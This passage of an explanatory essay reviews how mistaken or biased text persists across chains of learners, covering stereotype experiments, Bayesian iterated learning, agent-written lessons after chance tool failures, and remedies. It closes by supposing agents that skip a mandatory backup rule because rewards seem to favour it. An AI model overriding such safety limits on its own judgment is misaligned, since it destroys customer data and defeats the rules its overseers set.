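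Members of both groups actually shared at the same rates, between 30% and 70% of the time. For 160 rounds, participants chose between one member of each group and saw whether the chosen player shared. In a later test without feedback, they preferred the players who had shared more, but also favoured the group that the text had praised. The best-fitting model combined a prior with separate learning rates for the two groups. Participants expected less from the disparaged group and did not raise that expectation enough when its members shared.

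Missing evidence can't explain this either. Participants knew that exactly one of the two players would share in each round, so they could infer one player's result from the other's.

New participants who had never read the descriptions then watched the choices and results of earlier participants, and came to favour the same group. Their preference was about 40% as strong as that of the people they had watched, based on regression coefficients that are only roughly comparable between samples.

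In one study, the descriptions had no reliable effect on a later decision. After the main game, which allowed two seconds per choice, participants could entrust money to each player with no time limit. They entrusted more to players who had shared more.

This evidence comes closest to showing an entrenched social bias, but the experimenters wrote the descriptions for the experiment, so the results can't show whether an author's own bias affects what readers learn. No published study seems to have shown that an identifiable author's social or political bias became entrenched in this way, in people or in language models. Researchers could test this by measuring the biases of several authors, assigning their texts to learners at random, and checking after long experience whether each learner's remaining bias matched that of the author it had read.

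### What survives a chain of learners

The observers in that experiment were one step away from the text, but notes can pass through many more learners, each reading what the last one wrote. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if the learners have no other information. In their model, all learners share the same prior. Each learner receives data from its predecessor, such as sentences in a language, and combines them with the prior by Bayes' rule. It then draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

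They proved that the chance of a late learner holding a given hypothesis approaches the prior probability of that hypothesis, whatever the first learner saw. Intuitively, this happens because every learner applies the prior again, while the original data enter the chain only once. If the learners' hypotheses already follow the prior, the data they produce occur exactly as often as a Bayesian with that prior would expect. Averaging the next learner's posterior over such data gives the prior back, so the chain stays there. The chain also approaches the prior from any starting point, provided that every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other.

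Suppose the first learner receives the false claim that option D pays off 80% of the time and treats it as data from 10 trials. Each learner's prior averages 50% and also counts for 10 trials, and each learner passes on 10 invented outcomes that reflect its belief. The first learner estimates 65%, halfway between the claim and the prior. The second inherits data that average 65% and estimates 57.5%. Each step halves the estimate's distance from 50%, so about 3% of the original distance remains after five steps. If the inherited data counted for 90 trials, 90% of the distance would remain after each step and 59% after five.

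The false claim fades, but the learners don't necessarily approach the truth. D pays off 40% of the time, but the chain's estimate moves toward 50% because nobody tries D. If the writer's error had agreed with the readers' prior, it would never have faded. Errors may persist this way among copies of one language model that leave notes for each other, since the copies have the same weights and presumably much the same prior.

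The result no longer holds when learners have fresh experience, because that experience brings in information from outside the chain at every step. The table shows the average estimate of D when each learner also tries D a number of times.

| Learner | No trials of its own | 10 trials each | 90 trials each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 57% | 45% |
| Second | 57.5% | 49% | 41% |
| Fifth | 51% | 45% | 41% |
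| Eventually | 50% | 45% | 41% |

With 10 trials per learner, the chain settles halfway between the prior and the truth. With 90, it comes close to the truth within two steps. Both results require the learners to try D. If they all obey a message warning against D, they add no experience of it and the original result applies again.

The result also assumes that learners pick their hypotheses at random. Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners always pick the likeliest hypothesis, the outcome depends on how informative the messages are as well as on the prior. Suppose two hypotheses have prior probabilities of 80% and 20%, and each learner passes on one message that correctly indicates its hypothesis 70% of the time. A message in favour of the unlikely hypothesis can't outweigh the prior, so every learner adopts the likely one. If messages are correct 90% of the time, every learner adopts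 the hypothesis its message indicates, and in the long run each hypothesis is held half the time. Learners who picked at random would end up at 80% and 20% in both cases. Since language models often choose almost deterministically, a chain of them could exaggerate a shared prior or fail to reflect it.

### Ten generations of players

Colas and colleagues tested chains of ten copies of their Bayesian game-playing program, in which each learner did have some experience of its own. Each copy had two lives in a game and then wrote a message for the next. Performance rose over the generations in eight of the ten games, and the first generation had already mastered the other two. Across all ten games, each later generation scored 0.44 to 0.57 higher than the first on the area measure, which runs from 0 to 1. Two lives are too few to learn most of these games, so the gain must come largely from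 what earlier players wrote.

In *plaqueAttack* and *relational*, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. Players can survive in *plaqueAttack* either by eliminating the attackers or by winning back damaged bases. Colas and colleagues explain that a message could describe only one of these strategies and so steer later players away from exploring the other. The omission could persist even if every sentence in the message were true.

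This explanation is plausible, and it resembles what happened when an adult showed children one function of a toy, but it was offered after the fact. Colas and colleagues don't report how often each generation used each strategy, and they didn't compare these chains with others whose messages named both strategies. Setbacks can also happen without a faulty message, because one wrong push in *relational* can make a level impossible even for a player that knows the rules.

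### Lessons written from bad luck

Chains can also pick up new errors. Agents that write lessons after each task may treat a chance result as a reason to change what they do. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) measured one step of this process in 256 invented situations. In each, an agent had a recurring job, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. One tool had succeeded in 80 to 93% of its past runs and the other in 50 to 70%, according to a log of 180 to 365 runs per tool.

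In the most important condition, the agent in a scripted previous run sensibly picked the better tool, but the tool failed by chance. A language model then wrote a lesson from that run, following the instruction that ReasoningBank, a published memory system, uses after failures. A new session of the same model received the lesson, the full log and the previous result, and named the tool it would use next.

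Across 11 models, the fresh sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. One failure should hardly have mattered. If a tool has succeeded in 209 of 240 runs, another failure lowers its success rate from 87.1% to 86.7%.

Some of these choices are more defensible than others. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the logs that described failures as independent one-off events. It was about 18 points in the logs that left this open, where a reader could reasonably suspect that the tool had just broken. Even so, the lesson contained no observation that the reader lacked, so a reader that knew where it came from had no reason to give it extra weight.

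Models varied widely around this average. Qwen 3.8 Max picked the worse tool 39% of the time after reading its failure lesson, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 28% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect. Models picked that tool next 0.4% of the time with the resulting lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

The error may come from the reader as much as from the writer. In three cases that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson was to try the other tool after an error within a run, and the reader applied this advice to its first choice in the next run. He did not measure how often that happens. His test also stops after one lesson and one reading, so we don't know whether a chance failure would remain in notes that an agent keeps revising.

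### What the remedies repair

Forced exploration supplies missing evidence, so it helps when an instruction gives a false warning or leaves something out. It worked much better than a warning for two of the three models that faced misleading option names. It helps less when a learner sees the evidence but discounts it. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 20 people saw the outcomes of both options after every choice, which is more evidence than any exploration rule could give them. The participants still learned faster from outcomes that supported their choice, whether those were good results for the option they had taken or bad results for the one they had rejected.

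Telling people to disregard the text did not help much either. Schultner and colleagues told some participants that the group descriptions were unreliable stereotypes, and in one study made them pass a quiz on their instructions before starting. These participants favoured the praised group at least as strongly as those in an earlier study without the warning.

Colas and colleagues propose using several teachers to remedy the loss of strategies, but they did not test the idea. It would depend on the teachers making different mistakes. If three teachers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time. If all three learned their mistakes from the same file, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. Agreement can also be illusory, as it was with the ten invented raters in the pain study.

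Weighting advice by the adviser's record has better direct support, since the procedure that Robinson and colleagues tested undid most of the harm from misleading advice. Calibration gating, a related method, was less successful. Because a record depends on outcomes that can be checked, it can't show that a warning is wrong if everyone obeys it, or help judge a preference between equal options.

Withdrawing the text works well if it happens early. In Nakayashiki's experiment, replacing the failure lesson with an irrelevant note reduced bad choices to 0.4%. But withdrawal would not have helped the observers in the stereotype experiment, because they had no text, and it can't remove a claim already copied into weights or notes.

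Nakayashiki also tried to prevent the error when the agent writes the lesson. He added three sentences asking the writer to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known before the outcome, and the rate of worse choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. A different instruction, worded the same after success and failure, let the writer say that nothing needed to change, and it brought the rate down to 3.1%. Neither instruction clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Every failure in the test was bad luck, so the test could not show whether a writer with these instructions would also overlook a tool that had really broken.

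A record of the adviser's accuracy looks like the best of these remedies for ordinary factual claims that the agent keeps testing as it works. Correcting omissions and false warnings requires exploration, or a second writer who knows something different. None of the experiments offers a remedy for an inherited preference other than keeping it out of the text.

### Directives that ought to outlast contrary rewards

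Some directives are meant to persist, although persistence has so far been treated here as a fault. Vanlooy and colleagues make a mild case for persistence, arguing that when there are very many options, lasting doubts about the unexplored ones can keep people from being paralysed by what they might be missing.

The case for making instructions resist experience is stronger for safety limits. Suppose a rule requires a backup before every change. Skipping the backup saves a minute, but once in 1,000 changes it destroys a customer's data. After 100 changes, about 90% of the agents that skip backups will have seen only the saved time. If they learned only from their rewards, they would conclude that the rule was wrong. The few that learned otherwise would do so by destroying a customer's data. A developer who wants the rule to hold has to deliberately make it somewhat like a dogmatic prior.

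A mistaken or outdated limit lasts just as well as a sound one. This is a real drawback, but it doesn't mean the agent's own rewards should be able to override the limit. A developer can instead check on a copy of the data whether a missing backup still does any harm, and then change the rule for every agent at once. To do this, the developer needs the file to record why the limit exists because, as with the rule about the staging server, they can't learn the reason from the instruction alone or from the agent's rewards.
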